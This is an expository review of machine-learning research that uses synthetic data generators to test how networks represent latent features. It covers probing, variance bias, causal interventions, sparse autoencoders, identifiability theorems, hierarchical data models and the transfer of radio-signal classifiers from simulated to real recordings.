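Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, probed image networks before and after training. Each image in their Trifeature dataset shows one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. In their Navon dataset, a large letter (the shape) consists of small copies of another letter (the texture). They fitted linear probes to the upper layers of two standard networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, using images in which the features were uncorrelated, so that a probe could not predict shape from colour.

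Probes could recover much of this information even from untrained networks. In an untrained AlexNet, a probe of the last convolutional layer identified every colour in Trifeature. In Navon it identified both the shape and the texture more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Without testing an untrained network, a researcher could easily attribute such scores to training.

Training a network to classify one feature made that feature more readable, unless it was already perfectly readable. The other features became less readable but could still be read with above-chance accuracy.

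When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, colour was almost perfectly readable after training and shape much less so. In some layers, shape was less readable than before training. When shape and texture were the two predictive features, shape was more readable. In both cases, the feature that was easier to read before training was also easier to read afterwards. Readability in an untrained network could therefore serve as a measure of availability that does not depend on which feature the trained network uses, but the evidence for this comes from only two pairs of features.

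Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether networks rely on an easy feature over a harder one that predicts the label better. Each input had 32 bits. Half of the bits contained a feature that a weighted sum can extract, and the other half contained one that depends on whether two particular bits differ. The hard feature gave the right label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied the easy feature's predictivity from 50% to 100%. The two features err independently, so the best rule always follows the more predictive one. Yet the networks relied more on the easy feature even when it was right only 80% of the time.

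Probes could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. When the network did not use the feature, a probe could still read a single bit from the hard half about 80% of the time, so the network had kept some information about individual bits without combining them into the feature.

The networks had only 256 training examples. If Marty and colleagues are right that more data favours more complex rules, networks with more examples should keep using the hard feature until the easy one is almost as predictive. Training time also matters. When the easy feature was right 65% of the time, the networks learned it first, and it became less readable as they learned the hard one. An early probe would therefore have given a misleading picture of the final network.

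### Equal accuracy, unequal variance

In those experiments, the features competed to predict one label. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, removed the competition by training networks to predict several independent features, each through its own output. In the basic experiment, the easy feature was the value of one input bit, and the hard feature was the parity of four other bits. The networks predicted both perfectly on held-out inputs.

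The researchers then measured how much of a layer's activity each feature explains. A probe predicts a feature from the activations, whereas this measure predicts the activations from the feature:

R² = 1 − Σ_i ‖h_i − ĥ_i‖² / Σ_i ‖h_i − h̄‖².

Here h_i is the list of activations for input i, h̄ is the average over all inputs, and ĥ_i is what a linear regression predicts from the feature's value alone. The researchers fitted the regression on one set of inputs and calculated R² on another.

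Suppose an easy feature moves the activations 3 units either way from their average, and a hard feature moves them 1 unit either way in a perpendicular direction. If nothing else varies, the easy feature explains 9/(9 + 1) = 90% of the variance and the hard one 10%, even though a probe can read both without error.

The trained networks showed the same kind of imbalance. In the last hidden layer, the easy feature explained far more variance than the hard one. The variance it explained kept growing long after the networks had mastered it, especially while they were learning the hard feature. A plot of the activations along the two directions of greatest variance showed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. Someone who saw only this plot could reasonably conclude that the network computed nothing but the easy feature. Keeping only those two directions left the network's answers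 about the easy feature perfect but reduced its answers about the hard feature to chance, where they stayed until the researchers kept at least four directions.

#### Where the imbalance comes from

One possible cause of the gap is that networks learn the easy feature first. Training on the hard feature alone before adding the easy one narrowed the gap but did not close it. Another is that a network can compute parity through various intermediate steps, and a regression on parity alone misses their activity. The researchers therefore repeated the regression with a separate variable for each of the 16 patterns of the four bits. The gap then disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first but remained large in networks that had learned both together, so neither cause alone explains it.

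Features present in 10% of the inputs also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that networks learn common features earlier because these features affect more training updates. But part of the difference would appear even if the network represented both features in the same way. A feature that is present in a share p of inputs and shifts the activations by a distance D contributes p(1 − p)D² to the variance, which is 0.25D² for the common feature and 0.09D² (36% as much) for the rare one.

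The bias does not always favour easy features. Some fully connected networks trained with dropout and the Adam algorithm showed a slight bias towards the hard feature by the end of training. In ResNets trained to identify the colour, texture and shape of a single object, shape explained the most variance, although the networks learned colour first. In transformers, features that came earlier in the output generally explained more variance in the layer just before the output.

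#### Small variance can still matter

To test whether the networks used this activity, the researchers changed it. For each feature, they subtracted the activations predicted when it was absent from those predicted when it was present, then added or subtracted multiples of this difference. Shifting the activations this way for the easy feature reversed the network's answer about that feature for every input without affecting its answers about the hard one. Shifting them for the hard feature reversed only the answers about that feature, unless the shift was extremely large.

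The hard feature needed a smaller push because its two values are closer together. In the 90% example, if the network separates a feature's two values at the midpoint, reversing the hard feature takes a push of just over 1 unit, and reversing the easy one takes just over 3. Although the hard feature had low variance, it fully controlled its own output.

However, variance can affect later learning. The researchers trained new classifiers on the networks' activations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one.

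Unequal variance can also distort comparisons between networks. A common method measures the distances between a network's activations for all pairs of inputs, then correlates these distances with another network's. By this measure, two networks that both computed parities could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features.

### Readable but unused

A probe can also read a variable that the network ignores, for example from hidden units whose outgoing weights are zero.

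Something similar may have happened in the experiments of Lovering and Pavlick, whose image classes combined a layout, a shape and an edge style. They based their tests on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1998 account of what concepts must be:

- **Grounding.** The network's labels should follow the visual properties that define the classes. Besides the usual images, the researchers used training images in which colour matched the class 99% of the time. Networks with earlier training on other images still labelled about 75% of the test images correctly when colour no longer helped, compared with 5.6% for guessing.
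- **Types.** A probe that has learned to read an ingredient in some classes should also recognise it in others. The probes managed this about 75% of the time after learning from one class per ingredient value, and more often after learning from several.
- **Modularity.** Removing one ingredient from the activations should leave the others readable. It largely did, although less consistently for probes that had learned from few classes.
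- **Causality.** The network's answers should depend on the ingredients in its activations. This is the removal test that all five networks failed.

After the removal, the probes performed close to chance on the removed ingredient, but the classifier still used information about it. The probes and the classifier were both linear and worked on the same activations, so the classifier must have used directions that the probes did not. One explanation is that the network represents each combination, such as "horizontal ovals", separately from its ingredients. Another is that the removal was incomplete. Repeating it did not solve the problem, because further rounds also damaged information about the other ingredients.

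Lovering and Pavlick also checked, layer by layer, whether the ingredients determine the class. If they do, a network that mistakes an oval for a rectangle should choose the corresponding wrong class. In most layers, the overall error rate was close to what the probes predicted, but the errors occurred on different images than the probes predicted. They consider this inconclusive because the probes and the classifier might both have been guessing on the same difficult images.

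### Changing activations without creating unnatural ones

Changing the activations may produce a state that no input would produce. For example, every image in Lovering and Pavlick's dataset has a layout, so activations with the layout erased never occur naturally. This makes it hard to know what a network's response to them shows about how it normally works.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that this problem is common. Suppose a layer has two units and its natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but taking the first value from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle at a distance of 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping values like this can create unnatural activations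 for any shape except a box aligned with the units. They also tested three common methods of changing a language model's activations, and each produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones.

Many conclusions still hold if such a difference does not affect the later layers. To show how it can mislead, the researchers built a small network with three hidden units that outputs "A" whenever any of these units is active. They took two natural inputs from each class and added the average difference between the classes to the B inputs' activations in the layer before the three units.

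| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, example 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, example 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, both examples | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, example 1, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, example 2, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both B inputs now receive the answer "A", but the first does so only through unit 3, which is never active on natural inputs. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the network uses the added difference to recognise class A. In an extended version of the network, the same change has no further effect in some contexts but produces a third answer, "C", in others, which a researcher who tested too few contexts would miss.

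Grant and colleagues reduce the problem by penalising the distance between the changed activations and the average of natural activations with the intended feature values. On synthetic data with ten classes, they compared learning the changes from this penalty alone with learning them from the network's answers. The distance from the natural distribution along the feature dimensions was 0.007 with the penalty and 0.032 without it, and both methods produced the intended answer more than 99% of the time. They stress that a smaller distance lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but does not eliminate it.

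A generator allows an even more direct check of whether changed activations are ones the network would naturally produce. In the two-tone case, a researcher could change the activations that seem to represent a frequency of 5 cycles into those for 12, then regenerate the same wave at 12 cycles with its phase, amplitude and noise unchanged. Running the network on the regenerated wave gives its natural activations for 12 cycles. If the changed activations are far from these, a change in the network's answer is weak evidence about how it normally works.

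### Hierarchical data with known latent variables

The datasets described so far have only a few latent variables, none nested inside another. Real categories are often nested, as a spaniel is a dog and a dog is an animal. *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson, 2026) presents a generator with this kind of hierarchy. Percolation theory is the branch of physics that studies the clusters that form when sites on a grid fill at random.

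The generator starts with separate points and joins them, two groups at a time, until they form a cluster. Each merger creates a latent variable that belongs to every point in the new group, and each single point has one of its own. All of these variables have values drawn from a standard normal distribution. The number that the network must predict for a point is

y = (z₀ + z₁ + … + z_d) / √(1 + d),

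where z₀ belongs to the whole cluster and z_d to the point alone. For example, a point with the values 0.8, −0.3 and 1.1 has a target of 1.6/√3 = 0.92. In a cluster of 200,000 points, an average point goes through about 560 mergers, so each variable contributes very little to the target.

The generator turns the points into network inputs by placing linked points near each other in a 100-dimensional space. It can also produce many clusters of very different sizes, and clusters twice as large are about 5.7 times rarer.

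Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson trained one network on a single cluster and another on many clusters. The first explained 94% of the variance in the target and the second 88%, compared with 51% and 39% for a linear model. But a rule that copies the target of the nearest known point scored 94% and 86%. Predictive performance therefore does not show whether the networks learned the hierarchy or interpolated between nearby points.

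Linear probes recovered the latent variables more accurately from the networks' activations than from the raw inputs. The advantage was smaller for variables shared by many points, perhaps because large groups are already easy to recognise from their positions. There was no clear trend across layers, so the networks did not seem to build the sum step by step from large groups to small ones.

These results do not show how much the networks' training contributed, because the comparison was with raw inputs rather than an untrained network. In the single-cluster experiment, the probe of the raw input used 100 numbers, the probe of a block's output used 256, and the probe of the hidden units inside a block used 1,024. The probes' accuracy increased in the same order. Random nonlinear units might also have made the variables easier to read, and probing an untrained network of the same size would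 test this. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson describe their experiments as a proof of concept and say that researchers would have to change the activations to test specific claims about how the networks work.

### Good reconstruction, poor recovery

Researchers can only probe for variables they have already named, whereas sparse autoencoders are meant to find features without labels. They learn to reconstruct a network's activations from a small number of active units, in the hope that each unit will correspond to one meaningful feature. Lampinen and colleagues warn that these methods may neglect low-variance features, because they are trained to reduce the squared error of the reconstruction.

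In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested several autoencoders on artificial activations with known features. Their generator assigns each of 16,384 features a direction in a 768-dimensional space, then adds up the directions of the active features, about 34 at a time. Because there are far more features than dimensions, the directions overlap.

Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose their active units one after another, gave the most accurate reconstructions but recovered the true features poorly. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, which made the features overlap more, reconstruction improved further and feature recovery worsened. Matryoshka autoencoders, whose smaller subsets of units must each reconstruct the activations on their own, reconstructed the activations poorly but recovered the features best. Their units detected the matching features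 with an F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for probes trained with the correct labels.

The comparison with probes is not quite even, because the probes had labels and covered only the 4,096 most common features. Each autoencoder had only 4,096 units, so it could not have given every feature its own unit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because real language models probably contain more features than any autoencoder has units. But all the autoencoders had the same number of units, so the limit does not explain why the ones that reconstructed the activations best were so poor at recovering the features.

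## What theory proves about recovering the generator's structure

Probing tests one trained network at a time. Some researchers have instead tried to prove when every network that reaches the lowest possible loss has recovered the generator's latent variables, a guarantee they call identifiability. Recovery is always defined up to a stated transformation, because a network could flip a variable's sign or double its scale without changing any answer.

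### Recovering latent variables from class labels

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove such a guarantee for ordinary classification. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the network gives the correct label. In their network, an encoder turns the input into a list of activations, and the last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of those activations. The network then converts the scores into probabilities so that the logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities equals the difference between their scores.

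A small example with sine waves shows how the guarantee works. Take noiseless 5-cycle waves of amplitude 1, and let the class depend on the phase φ. Three equally common classes have phases scattered around 0°, 120° and 240°. Within a class centred on φ_c, the density of φ is proportional to exp(κ cos(φ − φ_c)), so a larger κ means a tighter cluster. The classes overlap, and the cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives each class its true probability. The scores must then satisfy

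score₁₂₀ − score₂₄₀ = √3 κ sin φ,

score₀ − ½(score₁₂₀ + score₂₄₀) = 1.5 κ cos φ.

The scores are weighted sums of the activations, so sin φ and cos φ are too. A linear probe could therefore recover the exact phase, although each training label only indicated which of three clusters the input came from.

The theorem replaces the circle with a sphere in d dimensions. Each class has a vector v_c of length 1, and the generator draws the latent variables z, a point on the sphere, with density

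p(z|c) ∝ exp(κ⟨v_c, z⟩),

where ⟨v_c, z⟩ is the sum of the products of their coordinates. This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a normal cloud confined to the sphere. A function g then turns z into the input. It can be highly nonlinear, but it must be continuous and never produce the same input from two different values of z. The classes must be equally common. There must also be at least d + 1 of them, with vectors that point in enough different directions to span the whole space.

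The proof follows the same steps as the example:

1. The loss is lowest only if the network's class probabilities equal the true ones.
2. For any two classes a and b, this gives ⟨w_a − w_b, h(z)⟩ = κ⟨v_a − v_b, z⟩. Here h(z) is the list of activations and w_a holds the last layer's weights for class a.
3. The differences between class vectors cover every direction, so together these equations determine z. Two different values of z can't produce the same activations.
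4. The activations must therefore be h(z) = Bz for some invertible matrix B.

The encoder has undone g, apart from the linear transformation B. Each unit may still mix all the latent variables. B may also shrink some of them to a small share of the activity, so the theorem is consistent with the unequal variances that Lampinen and colleagues measured.

### Tests of the theorem

Reizinger and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 examples from generators of this kind and measured how much of the variance in the latent variables a linear probe could explain. They also tried two distributions that the theorem does not cover.

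| Dimensions | Classes | Distribution within a class | Covered by the theorem | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 10 | yes | 99.8% |
| 5 | 10 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 10 | yes | 97.5% |
| 10 | 100 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 10 | yes | 97.2% |
| 20 | 100 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 10 | yes | 82.1% |
| 5 | 100 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 50 | yes | 65.5% |
| 5 | 100 | normal | no | 99.6% |
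| 5 | 100 | Laplace | no | 85.4% |

The worst result came from a generator that meets every assumption. With κ = 50 the clusters are tight, and the researchers suggest that too many samples lie close to the class centres. The loss also barely penalises small errors in the probabilities. At the centre of one class, the true log-odds against a class at a right angle to it are 50. A network that outputs log-odds of 10 has a loss of only about 0.00005 there, so further training can reduce the loss very little, even though the proof requires the exact value.

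The researchers also trained networks to classify the objects in standard collections of computer-drawn images, then used linear probes to read other variables. In the Shapes 3D collection, the correlation between the true and predicted object size was 0.21 when the probe used the pixels and 0.99 when it used a trained ResNet18. This result is weaker support for the theorem than it seems, because the collection combines every shape with every size. Size is therefore unrelated to the class, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a linear probe to recover it. Something else must explain the result, perhaps the design of the network, and a comparison with an untrained ResNet18 would have helped test that possibility.

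Reizinger and colleagues tested both trained and untrained networks on ImageNet photographs. Probes could decode most of the human-annotated properties from the trained networks, although a few, such as brightness, could also be decoded from the untrained ones. Reizinger and colleagues accept that these properties are probably not the true latent variables of photographs.

### What the lowest loss leaves undetermined

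If the sine-wave task had only two classes, with phases around 0° and 180°, the difference between their scores would be 2κ cos φ, so waves with phases of 40° and −40° would have the same class probabilities. The network could give these waves the same activations or different ones without changing its loss.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove a theorem that covers such cases. They assume that the true score of each class is a weighted sum of the latent variables, and they count the independent directions in z that affect the class probabilities. If the encoder has at least that many units, then at the lowest loss

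h(z) = Az + ν(z),

where A is a matrix that preserves exactly those directions. The remainder ν(z) has no effect on the probabilities and can be any function of z. Suppose there are three latent variables, and the log-odds between two classes are 2z₁ + z₂. Every network with the lowest loss then contains this sum, but z₁ and z₂ need not be separately readable, and z₃ may be present, absent or distorted.

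The original two-tone task also has two classes, so the lowest loss determines only one number. For waves of a known amplitude a, the difference between the two scores must be

log I₀(aR₁₂) − log I₀(aR₅),

where R₅ and R₁₂ measure the strength of the input at 5 and 12 cycles, as in the best possible classifier. Nothing in the loss requires the network to recover the phase, and nothing requires it to discard the phase either, so the success or failure of a probe for phase is no measure of how well a network has learned the task.

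Strictly, neither theorem applies to the two-tone data. Both require each input to have only one possible z, but noise allows different frequencies, phases and amplitudes to produce the same 100 numbers. The formula for the score difference still holds, because it follows from the true class probabilities alone.

A layer can also have fewer units than there are relevant directions, in which case Zhou and Klindt show that the best encoder is generally nonlinear. They tested this with eight relevant directions and 64 classes. Nonlinear encoders came closer to the true class probabilities than linear encoders did when the layer had two, four or six units, and both were almost exact when it had eight or more. If a linear probe fails to find a variable in a narrow layer, the layer may therefore still encode that variable nonlinearly.

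#### When each unit matches one variable

Even with complete linear recovery, units would still mix several latent variables. Zhou and Klindt prove that under stricter conditions, each unit represents exactly one. The latent variables must be non-negative, with independent exponential distributions within each class, and every class must have the same entropy (a measure of spread). The layer must have exactly as many units as there are latent variables, and its activations can't be negative. Among all networks with the lowest loss and a given variance within classes, training must produce the one with the lowest average squared activation.

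The activity condition penalises units that mix variables. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent exponential variables with mean 1. A unit that copies z₁ has mean 1 and variance 1, so its average squared activation is 2. A unit that computes (z₁ + z₂)/√2 also has variance 1, but its mean is √2, so its average squared activation is 3.

In experiments with five latent variables and 100 classes, training approached this solution slowly. The researchers matched each unit to a variable and averaged the correlations. Only three of ten networks trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reached an average correlation of 0.9 within a million training steps, while all ten did with the strongest penalty.

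They then broke the assumptions one at a time, starting from a version that scored 0.994. Letting the activations go negative lowered the score only to 0.968. The score fell much further when the latent variables could go negative, to 0.770 with the sign of 10% of their values flipped and to 0.049 with half flipped. Zhou and Klindt warn that such tests do not show which assumptions are necessary, because they show only what one training procedure finds with limited data.

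#### Recovering more variables than the layer has directions

Individual variables may also be recoverable if only a few are active at a time. Suppose two units represent three variables along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and only one variable is nonzero at a time. If the activations are (2, 2), the third variable must equal 2. Zhou and Klindt prove that a network with the lowest loss keeps enough information for this kind of decoding, as long as the directions that affect the class probabilities contain enough information themselves.

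They tested it with 16 variables and eight relevant directions. A decoder that looked for solutions with few active variables recovered almost everything, whereas an ordinary linear probe explained only about half of the variance. When the method also had to learn the directions from the activations alone, as a sparse autoencoder must, the average correlation with the true variables was about 0.86 with one active variable at a time, and lower with two or three. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any method will find these directions, so it is compatible with the poor recovery that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw in some autoencoders.

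### How many examples recovery takes

The identifiability theorems assume unlimited data. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, a generator for studying how much data a network needs. It builds an input from the class downwards, much as a grammar builds a sentence. The class expands into a short group of symbols, each symbol expands into another group from the next level's vocabulary, and so on for L levels. The network receives only the symbols at the bottom level.

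Every class and every symbol has m possible expansions, which the researchers call synonyms. They choose the expansion rules at random and keep them fixed for the whole dataset. No two symbols share an expansion, so each group of symbols has only one possible parent. Swapping synonyms never changes the class, so the choice of synonym is a nuisance factor.

Take 8 classes, 8 symbols at each level, 8 synonyms and 3 levels, with every expansion a pair. The class becomes two symbols, then four, then eight. This takes seven expansions with 8 options each, so the generator can produce 8 × 8⁷ = 8⁸ different inputs, or about 16.8 million. Convolutional networks with one more layer than the hierarchy has levels learned such tasks from about

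P* ≈ n_c m^L

examples, where n_c is the number of classes. Here that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096, or one in every 4,096 possible inputs. The researchers counted a task as learned when the test error fell below a tenth of the error from random guessing.

#### Why this number

Synonyms, which are pairs of symbols generated by the same parent, have the same relation to the class because the class affects them only through that parent. Given enough examples to measure how often each pair occurs in each class, a network can therefore group synonyms together.

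The first two positions of the input can hold 64 different pairs, and there are 8 classes, which makes 512 combinations of pair and class. With 4,096 examples, each combination occurs about eight times, with sampling noise of about √8 ≈ 2.8, or 35%. The random rules also make the true frequencies vary by about 35% between pairs that are not synonyms. With fewer examples, the sampling noise hides these differences. Cagnetta and colleagues prove that a single training step on enough data gives synonyms the same activations in a simplified network that sees only one group of symbols.

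To test whether full networks do the same, they replaced groups of symbols with synonyms and measured how much each layer's activations changed, relative to the average difference between two unrelated inputs. In the 8-class example, this sensitivity fell at about the same number of training examples as the test error. The second and later layers became insensitive to synonyms at the bottom level, the third and later layers to synonyms one level up, and so on. The networks thus discarded a nuisance factor, the choice of synonym, although the identifiability theorems don't rule out keeping it.

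Two-layer networks needed a number of training examples proportional to the number of possible inputs. The experiments tested this only on two-level hierarchies, but the number of possible inputs grows so quickly with added levels that the same scaling would soon make learning infeasible. Deep networks did no better in the "lazy" regime, where training barely changes the internal features and the network behaves like the kernel methods used to analyse shortcut bias.

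A hierarchy alone is not enough, however. Cagnetta and colleagues made another version that kept the synonyms and levels but made every group of symbols equally common in all classes, so no single group helped predict the label. The error of deep networks stayed close to chance, even when they were trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs. The parity features that Paren used are difficult for the same reason.

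The researchers calculate that fewer than P* examples could be enough. Applying a clustering method after the first training step could identify synonyms from about √n_c × m^L examples, or roughly 1,450 in this case. They leave open whether ordinary training can succeed with that few.

#### Adding irrelevant positions

In real images, a feature can usually move a little without changing the class. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (Tomasini and Wyart, 2024) adds this to the model by placing each symbol at random among s₀ blanks, at every level. Convolutional networks then need about (s₀ + 1)² times as many training examples. With one blank per symbol, the input in our example would grow from 8 positions to 64. The required number of training examples would grow from about 4,000 to about 16,000, if the constant in the formula is close to one. The networks learned to ignore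 small shifts and synonyms at the same training set size.

### Structure that takes less data to recover

In a deep hierarchy, a class label correlates only weakly with the symbols at the bottom level, because every level in between weakens the correlation. In *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026) study methods that begin without labels. One simple method predicts a nearby symbol from each group of symbols, clusters the groups that give the same predictions, treating them as synonyms, and replaces each group with a new symbol for its cluster. It then repeats the procedure on the new symbols. The symbols being compared are equally close in the hierarchy in every round, so no round needs more data than the first.

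Korchinski and colleagues prove that this method recovers every level below the class from about v m³ examples, where v is the number of symbols per level. The number of levels changes this requirement only by a logarithmic factor. Training a network to predict hidden raw symbols takes about v m^(L+1) examples. The table applies these formulas to hierarchies of pairs with 16 classes, 16 symbols per level and 8 synonyms, ignoring constants and logarithms.

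| Levels | Learning from class labels | Predicting raw symbols | Predicting recovered symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,192 | 65,536 | 8,192 |
| 6 | 4.2 million | 33.6 million | 8,192 |

The method can't determine which top-level groups belong to which class without labels, but on the order of vm (here 128) labelled examples are enough for this last step.

The researchers found the same m³ growth in a neural network built to imitate the method and in data2vec, an existing training method in which a network predicts its own internal representations of hidden parts of the input. A transformer of the same size that predicted raw symbols needed far more data, as the formula predicts. For data2vec, the theory is an argument rather than a proof, because it assumes that training picks up any correlation that rises above the sampling noise.

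None of this would help in the earlier example with 8 symbols and 8 synonyms. In that example, the generator produces every possible string of eight symbols equally often, so unlabelled inputs contain no information about the rules.

#### Many noisy copies of a few variables

Shallow networks can also recover hidden structure if it has only one level. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026) considers labels that depend on a few hidden variables, each +1 or −1, when the network sees many noisy copies of each variable. For example, three hidden variables and 300 inputs give 100 copies of each variable. If each copy is wrong 20% of the time, about 80 of the 100 will be right, with a standard deviation of 4, so a majority vote is practically never wrong.

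Cornacchia and Massoulié prove that a two-layer network can learn any such function of the hidden variables, using a number of examples that grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of inputs. The proof requires that the number of hidden variables stays fixed, that each contributes a reasonable share of the signal, and that the total signal grows in proportion to the number of inputs. In their experiments with ordinary training, where the label was the product of three hidden variables, adding inputs beyond a certain number barely changed how many examples the network needed.

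The theorem guarantees that the network predicts accurately, but not that it has a separate unit for each hidden variable. In the proof, each first-layer unit computes a random weighted sum of all the hidden variables, with weights that give every combination of +1s and −1s a different total. N hidden variables have 2^N combinations, so the network in the proof becomes impractically wide unless N is small.

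### How far the proofs reach

Hermann and colleagues' generator for comparing a core feature with a shortcut meets Zhou and Klindt's assumptions, because the log-odds of its two classes are a weighted sum of the two latent variables. With the settings worked through earlier, every network with the lowest loss would weight them in the ratio 0.66 to 0.27 and have no shortcut bias. Yet the networks that Hermann and colleagues trained on 3,200 examples were often biased, so they had not reached the lowest loss. The theorem concerns the average loss over everything the generator can produce, but on a finite training set, a network can lower its loss further by giving every observed label a probability close to 1, including the roughly 9% that even the best rule gets wrong.

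This example also shows that identifiability doesn't rule out shortcuts. In the theorems, a shortcut is like any other latent variable that affects the class probabilities. With two classes, the theorems guarantee recovery of only the weighted sum, which mixes the shortcut with the core feature.

When a dataset violates an assumption, the guarantee no longer applies, but the network may still recover the variables. The normally distributed clouds in Reizinger and colleagues' experiments did not meet the theorem's assumptions, yet recovery was almost perfect. Some assumptions are needed only for a particular proof. Reizinger and colleagues' proof requires equally common classes, but Zhou and Klindt point out that unequal frequencies only add a constant to each class's score, which the last layer can absorb if it has a constant term.

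The sample-size results depend on the training method as well as the data. Cagnetta and colleagues established P* for full networks by experiment and supported it with a calculation for a much simpler network. According to Cornacchia and Massoulié, Ren and colleagues proved in 2026 that a deep convolutional network can learn the Random Hierarchy Model from essentially m^L examples, but the proof assumes the network is trained one layer at a time. Cornacchia and Massoulié's own proof covers a network whose first layer is trained for a single step, after which only the second layer is trained. All the results for the hierarchy also assume random rules, equally common synonyms and a tree of fixed shape. Korchinski and colleagues suggest next studying variable trees, rules that can apply to their own output and rules that depend on context, since natural language has all three.

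## Whether results on synthetic data hold for real data

The theorems and most of the experiments described so far concern data from a generator. Whether a result also holds for photographs, scans or measured signals depends on which of three claims it is meant to support:

- **A network trained on synthetic data works on real data.** Testing this takes real recordings with reliable labels, preferably from equipment and places that had no part in the design of the generator.
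- **A ranking of networks or training methods carries over.** Researchers have to train and score the same candidates on both kinds of data, and they need enough candidates to make agreement by luck unlikely.
- **A mechanism carries over**, such as the preference for available features. Here the synthetic result has to predict something about networks trained on natural data. The best test of that prediction changes one feature of the natural data and leaves the rest alone.

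A network trained on synthetic signals may fail on real ones because the generator left out echoes, even though the same architecture still outperforms others when retrained on real signals.

### Networks trained on simulated radio signals

Radio is a good field for testing the first claim, because engineers know the formulas for the transmitted waves and can record real transmissions. In *RF Signal Classification with Synthetic Training Data and its Real-World Performance*, Scholl (2022) trained networks to recognise 20 types of shortwave transmission, including Morse code, radio fax, voice and several kinds of radioteletype. Each input lasts about a third of a second. Scholl generated 11 training sets of 120,000 signals each. The first contained clean signals, and each later set added or changed one effect. Scholl tested the networks on about 135,000 snippets of real transmissions, recorded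 through one receiver at different times of day and year.

Networks trained on clean signals reached accuracies above 40%, compared with 5% for guessing. With the most complete training sets, accuracy on strong signals rose to 95%. Simulating a receiver tuned up to 250 Hz off the right frequency helped a lot, as did simulating a wide range of noise levels, the filter a receiver applies around a signal, and fading, which occurs when a signal arrives by several changing paths. Three different models of fading worked about equally well. Small errors in the sampling rate and bursts of noise like those from lightning made little difference.

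Adding random phase also had very little effect. Scholl concludes that the networks do not respond to absolute phase, but the order of the additions weakens this conclusion. The training signals already had frequency offsets, and an offset of only 3 Hz takes the phase through a full cycle within one input, so the networks had seen every phase before Scholl added random ones. Adding random phase to the clean signals would have been a better test.

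Joly, Cardoso and Gorce (2026), in *CorteXforge*, got a much worse result with RadioML 2018, a widely used synthetic collection. Its 24 classes are types of modulation, the ways of encoding information by varying a wave's amplitude, frequency or phase. According to *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026), the collection includes simulated fading, frequency offsets and timing offsets as well as noise. A network trained on it classified 61.4% of held-out synthetic signals correctly across all noise levels, and over 90% of the strong ones. Joly and colleagues then sent signals of the same 24 types between four radios in a shielded room and recorded nearly three million examples. The same network classified only 23.2% of these correctly, compared with the 4.2% expected from guessing.

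Accuracy rose with signal strength on the synthetic signals but showed no clear rise on the transmitted ones, which suggests that noise did not cause the drop. The network also assigned many modulation types to the same few classes. Joly and colleagues attribute much of the loss to other differences between simulated and transmitted signals. Their experiment can't show which differences matter, because amplifiers, oscillators and echoes all affected the transmitted signals at once, and settings such as the symbol rate may have differed too.

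An earlier study, *Training Data Augmentation for Deep Learning Radio Frequency Systems* (Clark, Hauser and colleagues, 2020), suggests that the path between transmitter and receiver matters. It simulated noise, tuning errors and sampling-rate errors, but not the effects of the air or the radios' own electronics on a signal. Networks learned these synthetic signals easily, but on recordings from an outdoor site their accuracy was generally no more than twice chance.

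In the task with ten classes, ten times as many synthetic training examples raised accuracy on the recordings by less than one percentage point, while ten times as many recorded examples raised it by about 15 points. The researchers also tried drawing the noise levels and errors in the synthetic data from values measured in the recordings. This multiplied the average accuracy by 1.05 in the task with 3 classes, 1.08 in the task with 5, and 0.95 in the task with 10.

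| | Scholl | Joly and colleagues | Clark and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 20 signal types | 24 modulation types | 3, 5 or 10, one of them pure noise |
| Simulated effects | Frequency, phase and sampling-rate offsets, noise, receiver filter, fading | Frequency and timing offsets, noise, fading | Frequency offset, sampling-rate error, noise |
| Real signals | Shortwave stations, one receiver | Four radios in a shielded room | Two radios at an outdoor site |
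| Accuracy on real signals | Up to 95% when strong | 23.2% over all noise levels | Generally below twice chance |

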